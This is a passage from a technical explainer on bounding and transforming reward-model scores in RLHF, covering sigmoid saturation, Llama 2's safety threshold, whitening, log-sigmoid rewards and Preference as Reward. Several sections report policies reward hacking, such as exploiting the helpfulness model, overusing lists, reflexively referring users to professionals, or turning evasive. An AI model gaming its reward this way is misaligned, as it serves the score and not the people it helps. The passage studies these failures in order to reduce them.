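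Scores between 0 and 1 can thus express any preference, provided that we subtract their logits instead of the scores themselves. The formula above is the Bradley-Terry model in its original form, with the odds s/(1 − s) as an answer's strength. If s and t were the probabilities that the two answers are good, independently of each other, P would be the probability that A is good given that exactly one of them is.

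In the chain example, a raw score of 0 for the middle answer gives squashed scores of 0.9, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. Each neighbouring pair has exactly the right preference of 75% without a multiplier. But the data don't fix the offset, so they don't support reading s and t as probabilities of being good.

Training is unchanged, so the raw scores still diverge on a pair where all annotators prefer the same response, and the squashed scores drift towards 1 and 0. If the two raw scores are equal and opposite, a gap of 5 between them gives squashed scores of 0.924 and 0.076, and a gap of 10 gives 0.993 and 0.007.

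Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to be correct up to a monotonic transformation, which keeps answers in the right order. Applying a sigmoid after training preserves that order, which is enough for picking the best of several answers but not for training a policy with a KL penalty. Rounding can still create ties. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, the sigmoid of any raw score above about 6.2 rounds to exactly 1, so all answers above that score tie. It is safer to rank by raw scores and use the squashed scores only where a fixed interval is needed. A sigmoid can also be applied to a centred score during policy training, as in Preference as Reward, where it has a clearer meaning.

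### Fading gradients

Squashing inside the loss changes how the reward model learns. By the chain rule, the gradient on one pair is

−k(1 − σ(k(s − t))) × [s(1 − s) × gradient of r_preferred − t(1 − t) × gradient of r_rejected]

The sigmoid adds the factors s(1 − s) and t(1 − t), which are its slopes at the two raw scores. The slope peaks at 0.25 for a raw score of 0 and falls to 0.0025 for a raw score of 6 or −6. Near the limits of the interval, large changes in the raw score therefore barely move the squashed one, an effect called saturation. The table shows the resulting force on the preferred answer's raw score.

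| Raw scores (preferred, rejected) | Ordinary pairwise loss | Sigmoid inside, k = 1 | Sigmoid inside, k = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6, 6 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| −2, 2 | 0.982 | 0.072 | 0.469 |
| 0, 0 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.575 |
| 2, −2 | 0.018 | 0.033 | 0.014 |
| 6, −6 | 0.000006 | 0.0007 | 0.0001 |

With squashed scores, a pair that the model ranks badly wrong gets almost no correction. With k = 1, the correction is about 550 times weaker than under the ordinary loss. Roitman describes a force that peaks when the two scores are similar, which is wrong for the ordinary loss but close to right for this one. A larger k strengthens the force in the middle of the range but still barely corrects a pair whose scores have both saturated. Starting the scoring head with small weights, so that all scores begin near 0.5, reduces the risk of saturation.

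The weak correction helps when the label is wrong. If a rater clicks the wrong button on an obvious pair, the ordinary loss pushes the model strongly towards the wrong order, while the squashed loss has almost no effect. *HelpSteer2-Preference* examines the opposite change, multiplying the loss by how strongly the raters preferred the winner. A model that is wrong by 3 points on a pair in the strongest category then has a loss of 9.15 instead of 3.05. This makes better use of raters' strong preferences but also increases the effect of their mistakes.

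Even with the sigmoid, the raw scores still diverge, because the squashed gap approaches its best value of 1 only as they go to infinity in opposite directions. The output stays bounded, but the loss still favors larger weights in the scoring head. With k = 1, the raw scores diverge faster than under the ordinary loss. The outer part of the force, 1 − σ(s − t), never falls below about 0.27, so only the sigmoid's slope slows the growth. If the two raw scores of one unanimous pair are free parameters that start at 0 and follow the gradient for 1,000 units of time, the raw gap reaches about 7.6 under the ordinary loss and about 11.2 under the squashed loss.

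### Robustness to strong preferences

Keeping predicted preferences away from 0 and 1 does bring a real gain in robustness, which Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, make precise. In any model that depends only on score gaps, the preference between answers i and j follows from their preferences against a third answer k, because the gaps add. The paper measures how fast the first probability changes when one of the others does. For the Bradley-Terry model the rate is

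p_ij(1 − p_ij) / (p_ik(1 − p_ik))

The denominator approaches 0 as p_ik approaches 0 or 1, so the rate has no upper limit.

In the paper's example, raters prefer i to k 99% of the time and k to j 2% of the time, and the training data has no comparisons of i with j. Two training runs estimate the first preference at 99.99% and 98.01%. The second run then predicts that i beats j 50% of the time. The paper gives 96% for the first run, but its formula yields 99.5%. Either way, a difference of about two percentage points in the estimate for i over k changes the prediction for i over j by nearly fifty points.

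Raw scores help explain this. A preference of 98.01% corresponds to a score gap of 3.9, and one of 99.99% to a gap of 9.2. The gaps in the two runs therefore differ by more than 5 points, but gaps in this range are hard to distinguish using preference data.

With the sigmoid inside the loss, no predicted probability can exceed σ(k), so the rate can't exceed 0.25 / (σ(k)(1 − σ(k))). This limit is 1.27 for k = 1, 25 for k = 4.6 and about 5,500 for k = 10. The rate in the example is 22, so making the multiplier k large enough to predict 99%, which takes about 4.6, restores nearly all of the sensitivity. Squashing the scores after the loss doesn't reduce the sensitivity, because it leaves the predicted preferences unchanged.

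Xu and Kankanhalli describe this as a basic trade-off between representing dominant preferences and being robust. They suggest accepting the sensitivity in models that only suppress unsafe behaviour in a limited domain, and weakening the dominant preferences in general-purpose models. They also prove that modelling rankings of three or more answers shrinks the sensitive region, though such rankings cost more to collect.

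Their experiment shows the effect in a language model but does not test a cap as a remedy. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct directly on invented preferences among a dog, a cat and a bird. The first animal beat the second in 99% of the examples, and no example compared the first with the third. They varied the share in which the second beat the third from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points. The trained model's preferences jumped from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. Some jumps did not occur where the theory predicted, which they suspect was due to existing biases in the model and difficulties in optimisation.

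### Bounded rewards in simulated control

Researchers who train simulated robots from preferences have bounded their rewards inside the loss for years. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) ask a teacher to compare short clips of a robot's behaviour. A small network gives each time step a reward, which a tanh keeps between −1 and 1. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for such methods, uses the same design. Both papers give improved stability as the reason for using the tanh and averaging three networks. The reward network in *PREDILECT* (2024) also ends in a tanh.

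These systems avoid the cap because they sum the rewards of all the steps in a clip before comparing clips. A 50-step clip can total anything from −50 to 50, so the gap between two clips can reach 100. Even the 10-step clips that PEBBLE uses for robot arms allow a gap of 20, or odds of almost 500 million to 1. The clip's length acts as the multiplier k. A language-model reward model usually gives one score to a whole answer, so there is no sum to widen the range.

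The bound on each step still limits what the reward can express. A robot that falls over loses at most 2 points relative to a perfect step, so an advantage of 0.05 on each of 50 steps outweighs the fall. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a final layer that scales rewards to between 0 and 1, and notes that this may impose an assumption that doesn't match the true reward. However, its table of settings lists either no final activation or a ReLU, which only removes negative values, so neither would keep rewards below 1. In B-Pref, the tanh gave the learned rewards a different scale from the true ones, but Lee and colleagues found the two reasonably well aligned.

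Neither PEBBLE nor B-Pref reports a comparison with and without the tanh, but the tanh may have affected another of PEBBLE's results. On a four-legged walking task, the robot learned better from comparisons of longer clips than from comparisons of single steps. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the extra context. But the tanh also limits the predicted preference between single steps to 88%, while the scripted teacher always preferred the step with the higher true reward. This limit may explain part of the difference.

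For language models, there appears to be no published experiment that trains the same reward model on the same data with and without a squashed head inside the pairwise loss. The nearest case is a penalty. The developers of InternLM2, an open language model, wanted their reward models' scores to stay between −5 and 5, so that they wouldn't have to retune PPO whenever a new reward model had a different spread. According to the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), they added this term for each score x to the ranking loss, with a weight λ:

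−(log(x + 5) + log(5 − x))

The penalty term rises to infinity as x approaches either limit. It allows gaps of almost 10, so predicted preferences are capped at about 99.995%, which hardly matters. It also gives a pair whose labels all agree a finite optimum, which the sigmoid does not. With the ordinary pairwise loss and λ = 0.01, for example, an isolated pair would settle at a gap of about 5.7. Because the loss uses the raw scores directly, badly ordered pairs keep their full correction. However, the penalty acts only on answers in the training data, so a new answer can still score above 5, which a sigmoid would prevent.

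## Llama 2: a 0-to-1 score for the safety test, an unbounded one for training

A developer who applies the sigmoid only after training can use the bounded score for one purpose and the raw score for another. Meta did this in 2023 with the chat version of Llama 2, its open-weight language model. Meta used a score between 0 and 1 to decide whether an answer was safe enough, then trained the policy with an unbounded score.

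Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because the two goals sometimes conflict and a single model may struggle to learn both. Its raters compared about 1.4 million pairs of answers, and for the safety pairs they also recorded whether each answer was safe. The helpfulness model ordered 63.2% of the helpfulness test pairs correctly, compared with 56.2% for the safety model. On safety pairs the safety model led by less, 64.5% to 62.8%. These figures are low partly because many pairs were nearly tied. When raters called one answer significantly better, the safety model was right 94.3% of the time.

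### The margin term

Raters chose among four strengths of preference, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". Meta put this information into the pairwise loss as a margin m:

L = −log σ(Δ − m)

Llama 2 tested margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the four strengths of preference, and a larger set of 3, 2, 1 and 0. A margin of m makes the loss treat a score gap of Δ as Δ − m. With a margin of 3, a gap of 2 has a loss of 1.313 instead of 0.127, and the gradient that widens the gap has a magnitude of 0.73 instead of 0.12.

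The margin only makes the gap m points wider at any given loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as ensuring a minimum gap, but other pairs can keep the gap below m. The margin also doesn't limit the gap when all raters agree.

The margin also widens score gaps that disagreement among raters would otherwise keep small. If three of four raters call A significantly better and the fourth calls B significantly better, the gap that minimizes the loss is 1.10 without a margin, 1.78 with a margin of 1, and 3.70 with a margin of 3. The sigmoid of the gap rises from 75% to 86% and 98%, so with a margin it no longer estimates the share of raters who prefer A.

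In Meta's tests, the margin raised average accuracy slightly, from 62.5% without it to 63.0% with the small margin and 62.9% with the large one. Most of the improvement came on clearly different answers, where accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.4% and 80.7%. The margin also pushed the scores towards two extreme clusters, especially when it was large. Meta warned that PPO can be sensitive to such changes in the distribution of scores and recommended further work on calibration.

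Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as the data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Lambert reports that the margin never became standard practice. He discusses it as a form of regularisation, but it makes the scores larger, unlike the penalties on score size described earlier.

### Switching between the two models

During policy training, Meta combined the two squashed scores with this rule:

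- if the prompt was tagged as likely to elicit unsafe answers, or the safety score was below 0.15, use the safety score;
- otherwise, use the helpfulness score.

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers scoring below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe (precision), and the threshold caught 55% of all unsafe answers (recall). The sigmoid maps a raw score of −1.73 to 0.15, so a raw-score threshold of −1.73 would have caught the same answers but been harder to read.

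The threshold matters most for untagged prompts, where its precision was probably lower than on the test set. In 18% of Meta's safety pairs only one answer was unsafe, and in 35% both were, so about 44% of the answers were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, the threshold wrongly flagged about 5% of safe answers. On ordinary prompts, where perhaps one answer in a hundred is unsafe, the same error rates would mean that about nine in ten flagged answers were safe. The true share may be lower, because raters wrote the safety prompts to be difficult. Each wrongly flagged answer has its helpfulness score replaced with a safety score below 0.15.

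The rule can also reward an unsafe answer more than a safe one. For an untagged prompt, an answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14. A safe but unhelpful answer to the same prompt might get a reward of only 0.05, its helpfulness score, and training would then favor the unsafe answer. Confining both models' scores to the same interval doesn't prevent this, because safety and helpfulness scores still needn't be comparable.

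### Undoing the sigmoid before policy training

Meta then undid the sigmoid by applying a logit to the combined score, and whitened the result by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Meta said it did this to increase stability and balance the score properly against the KL penalty. Three answers with raw scores of 2, 4 and 6 show the effect of each step.

| Raw score | After the sigmoid | After the logit | Logit, then whitened | Whitened without the logit |
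|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 2 | −1.22 | −1.40 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 4 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 6 | 1.22 | 0.85 |

The sigmoid shrinks the first gap to 0.101 and the second to 0.016. Whitening alone restores the overall spread but leaves the first gap more than six times as wide as the second. Applying the logit makes the two gaps equal again. Software can keep the raw score instead of computing the logit, which also avoids an infinite value when a squashed score rounds to 1.

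Dividing the scores by their standard deviation has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying β by that standard deviation. A given β therefore has a similar effect whether a reward model's raw scores spread over 2 points or 20. Meta used a β of 0.01 for its smaller models and 0.005 for its larger ones. If the reference model gives the three answers equal probability and β is 0.01, the optimal policy for the squashed scores would make the top answer 4.7 times as likely as the second. For the whitened logits, the ratio would be about 10^53, so the KL penalty would hardly restrain the optimal policy. Meta trained for only 200 to 400 iterations and stopped early based on held-out prompts, which probably kept the policy well short of that optimum.

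### What fixes the meaning of 0.15

The pairwise loss alone doesn't make a threshold meaningful, because adding a different offset to each prompt's scores leaves the loss unchanged. The table shows one safe and one unsafe answer with three different offsets. The last column gives the usual loss for yes/no labels, −log σ(r) for the safe answer plus −log(1 − σ(r)) for the unsafe one.

| Raw scores (safe, unsafe) | Squashed scores | Caught by the 0.15 threshold | Pairwise loss | Label loss |
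|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −2 | 0.88, 0.12 | the unsafe answer | 0.018 | 0.25 |
| 5, 1 | 0.99, 0.73 | neither | 0.018 | 1.32 |
| −2, −6 | 0.12, 0.002 | both | 0.018 | 2.13 |

The pairwise loss does not constrain each prompt's offset. *Poolwise* (2026), which studies the use of reward models across prompts, shows that changing these offsets can make differences between prompts account for none of the variation in scores or for nearly all of it. But a regression loss on ratings penalises an offset that departs from the average rating for that prompt. Safe and unsafe labels should anchor the scores in a similar way.

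Meta had such labels and added an auxiliary loss that trained the safety model to separate safe answers from unsafe ones. The labels mattered because in 82% of the safety pairs both answers were safe or both were unsafe, and the order of two such answers doesn't show whether they are safe. With the auxiliary loss, the share of unsafe answers that scored below 0.5 rose from 73.0% to 90.4%, while accuracy on pairs rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%. But lowering every score would also have raised that share, and Meta didn't report how many safe answers fell below 0.5 in this comparison. The precision and recall at 0.15 are better evidence that the threshold worked, at least on prompts like those in the test set.

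Meta also asked three annotators to rate answers on a seven-point scale and compared the ratings with the reward models' average scores. It concluded that the scores were well calibrated and could measure the quality of single answers. But average scores can rise steadily with the ratings even if offsets vary between prompts, so the result is better evidence for comparing models by their average scores than for applying a threshold to single answers.

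Some later systems rely more directly on labels. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs but the safety model on single answers to 106,000 prompts, each labelled safe or unsafe. They assigned each general query to either the safety or the helpfulness dataset, so the choice of reward didn't depend on a threshold. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) combines a ranking objective with a classification objective, much as Meta did. It reports better calibration and more accurate ordering of answers by severity, but attributes the latter mainly to extra training examples that differ in severity. The safety model in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) learned from pairs alone, so anyone setting a threshold on its scores would first need to check it against labelled answers.

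### How developers normalise scores

Whitening doesn't confine scores to a useful interval. In a batch of 512 answers, the size Meta used, a single score can lie up to 22.6 standard deviations from the mean. Common whitening methods differ mainly in where they get the mean and standard deviation.

| Method | Source of the constants | Removes prompt offsets? | Fixed interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring on demonstrations | average score of human-written answers | no | no |
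| Fixed mean and standard deviation | answers scored before policy training | no | no |
| Batch or running mean and standard deviation | recent answers to many prompts | no | no |
| Subtracting the group mean | other answers to the same prompt | yes | only if the scores already had one |
| Clipping | limits that the developer chooses | no | yes |

Most open-source PPO software normalises scores with the mean and standard deviation of a calibration dataset, according to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025). *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) describes implementations that estimate both before training and then keep them constant, so normalised scores can drift well above 0 as the policy improves. A mean and standard deviation computed from each batch change with the policy, but an answer's normalised score then depends on the other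 answers in its batch. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) documents a variant that rescales the scores and then restores their original mean, which would turn scores of 2, 4 and 6 into 2.78, 4 and 5.22.

Subtracting a single mean is unsuitable when scores differ systematically between groups. *Segmenting Text* found this when it rewarded each segment of an answer. Early segments tended to score low, so subtracting the overall mean made their rewards strongly negative, and the resulting policy was poor. The method therefore predicts a separate mean and standard deviation for each position in the answer. Scores can also differ between prompts, which developers can correct by sampling several answers to each prompt and subtracting their average score.

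Meta whitened the scores before subtracting the KL penalty, so whitening changed the balance between the two. *REINFORCE++* (2025) subtracts the penalty first and then standardises the result over a batch of typically 1,024 answers or more. This keeps the size of the policy updates steady, but doubling the reward model's scores still doubles their weight relative to the penalty.

Dividing by the standard deviation of a small group also removes information about how widely the rewards were spread. As *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out, rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 become the same three numbers as rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The paper instead subtracts the group mean and multiplies by 6, which keeps the results between −6 and 6 if the rewards lie between 0 and 1. In its comparison, the policy improved faster and reached higher rewards with this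 method. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, likewise found training more stable without the division when rewards were nearly identical, but the division made little difference when they varied more.

Clipping confines scores to an interval, but it gives the same reward to all answers that score beyond a given limit. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found the best limit hard to determine and recommended a loose one, combined with other constraints on the policy.

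Recent reward models are often trained without a bound on their scores. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) fits a 72-billion-parameter model with the ordinary pairwise loss and uses its raw score as a measure of quality. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* bounds its rewards only after fitting the Bradley-Terry scores. It standardises the scores among attempts at the same software task with the same test outcome, because scores from different tasks are not on a common scale. It then shrinks values near zero, so that small differences have little influence, and centres and bounds the result.

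## The log-sigmoid transformation: a ceiling without a floor

Meta undid the sigmoid before it trained Llama 2's policy, so the policy learned from unbounded scores. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed a transformation that keeps the upper half of the bound. They centre each score and take the logarithm of its sigmoid:

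u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

Here r_ref(x) is the raw score of a reference answer to the same prompt, and u is the reward used to train the policy. The reward model doesn't change. A sigmoid never exceeds 1, so its logarithm never exceeds 0, but the logarithm has no lower limit.

### Deriving the reward from a probability

Suppose that people would judge answer y to prompt x good with probability p(good | x, y). Wang and colleagues want the policy to produce the answers that the reference model would give if someone kept only the good ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each answer should then be proportional to

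π_ref(y|x) × p(good | x, y)

They raise p(good | x, y) to the power 1/β to make the strength of this selection adjustable. The optimal policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref(y|x) × e^(u/β), so it matches the adjusted selection when e^u = p(good | x, y). The right reward is therefore the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good.

If an answer is good with probability p, the power p^n is the chance that n independent raters all call it good. In the helpfulness experiments, β ranged from about 0.02 to 0.14, which corresponds to n from 49 down to 7.

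If the reward model had learned from good/bad labels on single answers, its raw score would estimate the logit of p(good | x, y), and the reward would be log σ(r). A pairwise reward model doesn't provide this probability, because its scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt.

Wang and colleagues call an answer good if a rater would prefer it to a reference answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), so any constant added to both scores cancels. The derivation assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the learned scores are accurate, and that training reaches the optimal policy. A "good" answer is also only better than the reference answer, which could itself be poor.

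### The shape of the reward

The log-sigmoid is the pairwise loss with its sign reversed. Its slope is therefore 1 − σ, which is also the size of the loss gradient with respect to a pair's score difference when the reward model is trained.

| Centred score | Log-sigmoid | Slope of the log-sigmoid | Slope of the ordinary sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −10.00005 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |
| −4 | −4.018 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
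| 0 | −0.693 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 4 | −0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 10 | −0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

At high scores, the two functions flatten in the same way. If two answers would beat the reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time, training on raw scores with β = 1 multiplies the odds of the second answer against the first by about 10, while training on the log-sigmoid multiplies them by only 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such answers apart, so they consider the tenfold shift unjustified.

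The protection depends on β. The transformation can raise an answer's odds relative to the reference answer by a factor of at most 2^(1/β), which is 2 for β = 1, 1,024 for β = 0.1, and about 10^15 for β = 0.02. With a weak KL penalty (small β), an answer that the reward model overrates can therefore still displace answers that are only decent, though it gains almost nothing over other high-scoring answers.

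When the centred score is very negative, the log-sigmoid reward is almost equal to it, so an answer scoring −50 gets a reward of about −50. The optimal policy would hardly ever give such an answer under either the log-sigmoid or an ordinary sigmoid, but the choice between them matters during training. If the policy's answers to a prompt score around −10, the log-sigmoid still gives almost full credit for any improvement, whereas the ordinary sigmoid gives almost none.

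The missing floor also has drawbacks. One extremely low score can dominate an update, and if the reward model wrongly gives a good answer such a score, nothing limits the effect of the error. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a win rate of 47.6% for the log-sigmoid transformation, against 70.8% for a two-sided bound. These drawbacks may help explain the difference.

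The reference answer's score sets where the curve bends. If it is far above anything the policy produces, all answers lie on the straight part and the transformation only subtracts a constant. If it is too low, the reward flattens before the answers are good enough. Wang and colleagues recommend the 85th percentile of the reference model's scores as a default. To estimate it, they sampled 64 answers to each prompt and trained two models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the scores from the prompt, assuming a bell-shaped distribution. For harmlessness, they instead used variations of "I can't answer that" as reference answers, since a refusal is already harmless enough.

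### Results for one quality

The experiments used Anthropic's human comparisons of assistant answers, about 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Wang and colleagues trained a 220-million-parameter reward model on half of each set and used the other half to train policies. They started each policy from a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and trained it with PPO for 20,000 steps, at several values of β. The baseline policies were trained on the raw scores of the same reward models.

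A larger PaLM 2 model compared each policy's answers with those of the reference model. As a second measure, a larger reward model that was not used in policy training scored the answers. An answer counted as a helpfulness win if it scored above the 85th percentile of the reference model's answers, and as a harmlessness win if it scored above the 95th. On both measures and for both qualities, policies trained on the transformed reward had higher win rates than those trained on the untransformed reward at every KL distance from the reference model.

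The larger reward model was trained on the same preference dataset as the small one, so it would miss errors that come from the data. Its threshold for helpfulness was also the transformation's reference percentile, which could have favoured the method. Wang and colleagues report consistent results with other percentiles, and the PaLM 2 comparisons didn't depend on a threshold. Neither measure involved new human judgements.

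Other evidence suggests that the policies improved for the expected reason. At similar KL distances, the transformed reward produced fewer very low scores and fewer very high ones. It also made two known shortcuts much less common. Policies trained on raw helpfulness scores often formatted their answers as lists, and those trained on raw harmlessness scores often told users to see a therapist, doctor or lawyer.

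In the helpfulness task, centring alone made no difference, as the formula for the optimal policy implies. The log-sigmoid alone, with the reference score fixed at 0 for every prompt, did worse than the raw score.

Developers who adopt the method have to retune the KL penalty. Because the reward flattens, moving the policy away from the reference model raises it less, and a given β leads to a smaller KL distance. To cover similar distances for helpfulness, Wang and colleagues used β from 0.09 to 0.29 with raw scores and from 0.02 to 0.14 with transformed ones.

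### Combining several scores

In a sum of raw scores, a high score on one quality can make up for a low score on another. An answer with centred scores of 4 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, for example, has the same total as one with 1.5 for both.

| Centred scores | Raw sum | Transformed scores | Transformed sum | Chance of being good on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, −1 | 3 | −0.02, −1.31 | −1.33 | 26% |
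| 1.5, 1.5 | 3 | −0.20, −0.20 | −0.40 | 67% |

Training a policy on the raw sum favours neither answer. Suppose these are the only two options and the reference model gives them the same probability. A policy trained on the transformed sum then produces the balanced answer 72% of the time with β = 1. With β = 0.1, the odds in favour of that answer are about 10,800 to 1.

The transformed sum behaves like a logical AND because adding logarithms multiplies probabilities. The exponential of −1.33 is 0.26, the product of 0.98 and 0.27, which are the first answer's chances of beating the helpfulness and harmlessness references. The slope is 0.018 for its helpfulness score and 0.73 for its harmlessness score, so a small gain in harmlessness raises the total about 41 times as much as an equal gain in helpfulness. An answer with a harmlessness score of −10 can't get a total above −10, however helpful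 it is. Because there is no floor, a very low score on one quality can outweigh any score on the other, even when the reward model that produced the low score is wrong.

Multiplying the probabilities requires the verdicts on helpfulness and harmlessness to be independent for a given prompt and answer. The two qualities may still be correlated across answers, as they are when refusals are harmless but unhelpful. Independence can fail if raters interpret an ambiguous answer differently. Someone who reads a remark as a joke may find it both more helpful and less harmful than someone who takes it literally.

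In the example, the balanced answer ranks higher whether or not the two verdicts are independent. Its chance of being good on both qualities is between 64% and 82%, while the first answer's is between 25% and 27%. The independence assumption matters more for borderline answers. If an answer has a 50% chance of being good on each quality, its chance of being good on both could be anything from 0 to 50%, while the formula gives 25%. If two reward models respond to nearly the same quality, the formula in effect counts that quality twice.

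For the combined experiments, Wang and colleagues used prompts only from the helpfulness data. The baseline was a weighted sum of raw scores, using the best weight between 0.1 and 0.9. They counted an answer as a win if the larger reward models scored it above the reference model's median for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Besides training policies, they tested best-of-k sampling, which generates k answers and keeps the one with the highest combined score, for k up to 191. When scores for two qualities are combined, the transformation can change which answer ranks highest.

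The transformed sum won more often in both settings, and its two scores were more often close together. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the gain in best-of-k sampling to the AND effect, since best-of-k stays near the reference model, where there is little reward hacking. The gap was much larger for policies far from the reference model, where the raw sum's win rate declined. The raw sum encouraged very high harmlessness scores even though harmlessness had the smaller weight, and the policy exploited the helpfulness model more to compensate.

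Wang and colleagues adjusted the reference scores rather than weighting the transformed scores, because a weighted sum would no longer be the log-probability of being good on every quality. A higher reference for helpfulness makes its reward flatten later, so training concentrates on helpfulness for longer. They used the median for both qualities in best-of-k sampling and raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile for policy training.

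In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) tried a steeper penalty for low scores. Their function doubles harmlessness scores below 0 and replaces a higher score r with log(r + 1), which grows slowly but has no ceiling. They left helpfulness scores unchanged and compared the result with a plain sum, using a 2-billion-parameter policy and a larger language model as the judge. Excluding ties, their policy won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons and 52% of the helpfulness ones.

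Flattening the high scores contributed little overall. Without it, the win rates were 65% and 60%. Without the steeper penalty, the policy became evasive and won only 7% of the helpfulness comparisons. A weaker penalty for harm should make a policy less evasive, so unstable training may partly explain this result. Maura-Rivero and colleagues didn't test their function against the log-sigmoid.

Other systems add a floor to prevent a veto, in which one bad score reduces the whole reward to zero. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which trains a model to arrange lists of recommendations, rescales each score to between 0 and 1, raises very low values to a small positive minimum, and combines the results through a weighted geometric mean. *C-MORAL* (2026), a method for designing molecules, also considers a smooth version of the minimum, which is closer to a strict AND. When the smoothing is slight, nearly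 all the incentive is to improve the worst quality, whereas the log-sigmoid would keep rewarding improvement in every quality still below its reference.

### Target-Aware Bounded Optimization

Weng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation*, use the same curve to strengthen a chosen attribute, such as an oil-painting style, in generated images and videos. They write it in terms of the softplus function, but it is equivalent to

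u = η × log σ((r − T)/η)

where T is the target level and η sets the width of the bend. With η = 1 and a reference score in place of T, this is the transformation of Wang and colleagues.

One target can serve all prompts because the reward model learns from labels that record whether a real image or video has the attribute. Weng and colleagues set T to the 75th percentile of the raw scores of real examples with the attribute, and η to half the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If those percentiles were 2 and 6, T would be 6 and η would be 2. The slope would be 0.88 at a score of 2, 0.50 at 6 and 0.12 at 10. If the reward model's scores were all 3 points higher, T would also be 3 points higher.

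For images, Weng and colleagues compared training curves for an oil-painting style and a faded vintage style. Image quality eventually declined when training used the raw score, but not when it used the bounded reward. For video, they trained a 14-billion-parameter generator to produce Japanese-style animation and tested it on 200 prompts, using a separate classifier to measure the strength of the style.

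| Measure | Before training | Raw reward | Bounded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the style (mean percentile) | 59.3 | 69.5 | 68.7 |
| VideoScore2 quality | 3.88 | 3.91 | 4.00 |
| VBench quality | 0.617 | 0.577 | 0.589 |
| Unwanted style on neutral prompts | 0 | 0.034 | 0.010 |

The bounded reward produced slightly less of the style, but better quality and less spillover into prompts where the style wasn't requested. The quality differences were small, and both rewards lowered the VBench score, mostly because the videos contained less motion.

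The bound can lose its effect under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which divides rewards by each group's standard deviation and so discards their spread. Two answers with centred scores of 4 and 6 have log-sigmoid rewards only 0.016 apart, while answers at −6 and −4 have rewards 1.98 apart, yet GRPO updates the policy equally strongly in both cases. Weng and colleagues therefore divide by a constant estimated at the start of each training stage. With a smaller video generator, their version scored 71.7 for the strength of the style, compared with 67.2 for ordinary GRPO. Their version also raised the target gradually and rebalanced the updates across the steps of video generation, so the bound may account for only part of the gain.

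## Preference as Reward: the probability of beating a reference answer

The log-sigmoid reward has a ceiling but no floor. Leaving out the logarithm gives it both. Fu and colleagues train the policy on the sigmoid of the centred score, averaged over M reference answers to the same prompt:

u(x, y) = (1/M) × Σ σ(r(x, y) − r_m(x))

Here r_m(x) is the raw score of the m-th reference answer, which the reference model generates. Each term in the sum is a Bradley-Terry probability, the reward model's prediction of how often raters would prefer the new answer to that reference answer. The reward u is therefore the predicted chance that the new answer beats a reference answer picked at random from the M. This method is called Preference as Reward (PAR).

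Suppose the new answer scores 4 and three reference answers score 2, 3 and 6. The new answer's chances of beating them are 88%, 73% and 12%, so its reward is the average, 0.58. As with the log-sigmoid, any offset the prompt adds to all the scores cancels.

Fu and colleagues use ten reference answers per prompt by default. The reference model never changes, so developers can generate and score these answers once, before training starts. One reference answer gave nearly the same training curves as ten.

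### Starting on the steepest part of the curve

At the start of training the policy is a copy of the reference model, so new answers and reference answers come from the same distribution. Either is equally likely to be better, so the average reward is exactly 0.5 on every prompt. The centred scores scatter around 0, where the sigmoid is steepest.

| Centred score | Reward | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
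| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 1.39 | 0.800 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

Without centring, the starting point depends on each prompt's arbitrary offset. If ordinary answers to a prompt have raw scores around 5, the policy starts where the sigmoid's slope is 0.007, and a small improvement increases the reward by about 1/38 as much as it would at 0. The slope is the same at −5. In the experiments, the sigmoid of the raw score did much worse than PAR with a single reference answer.

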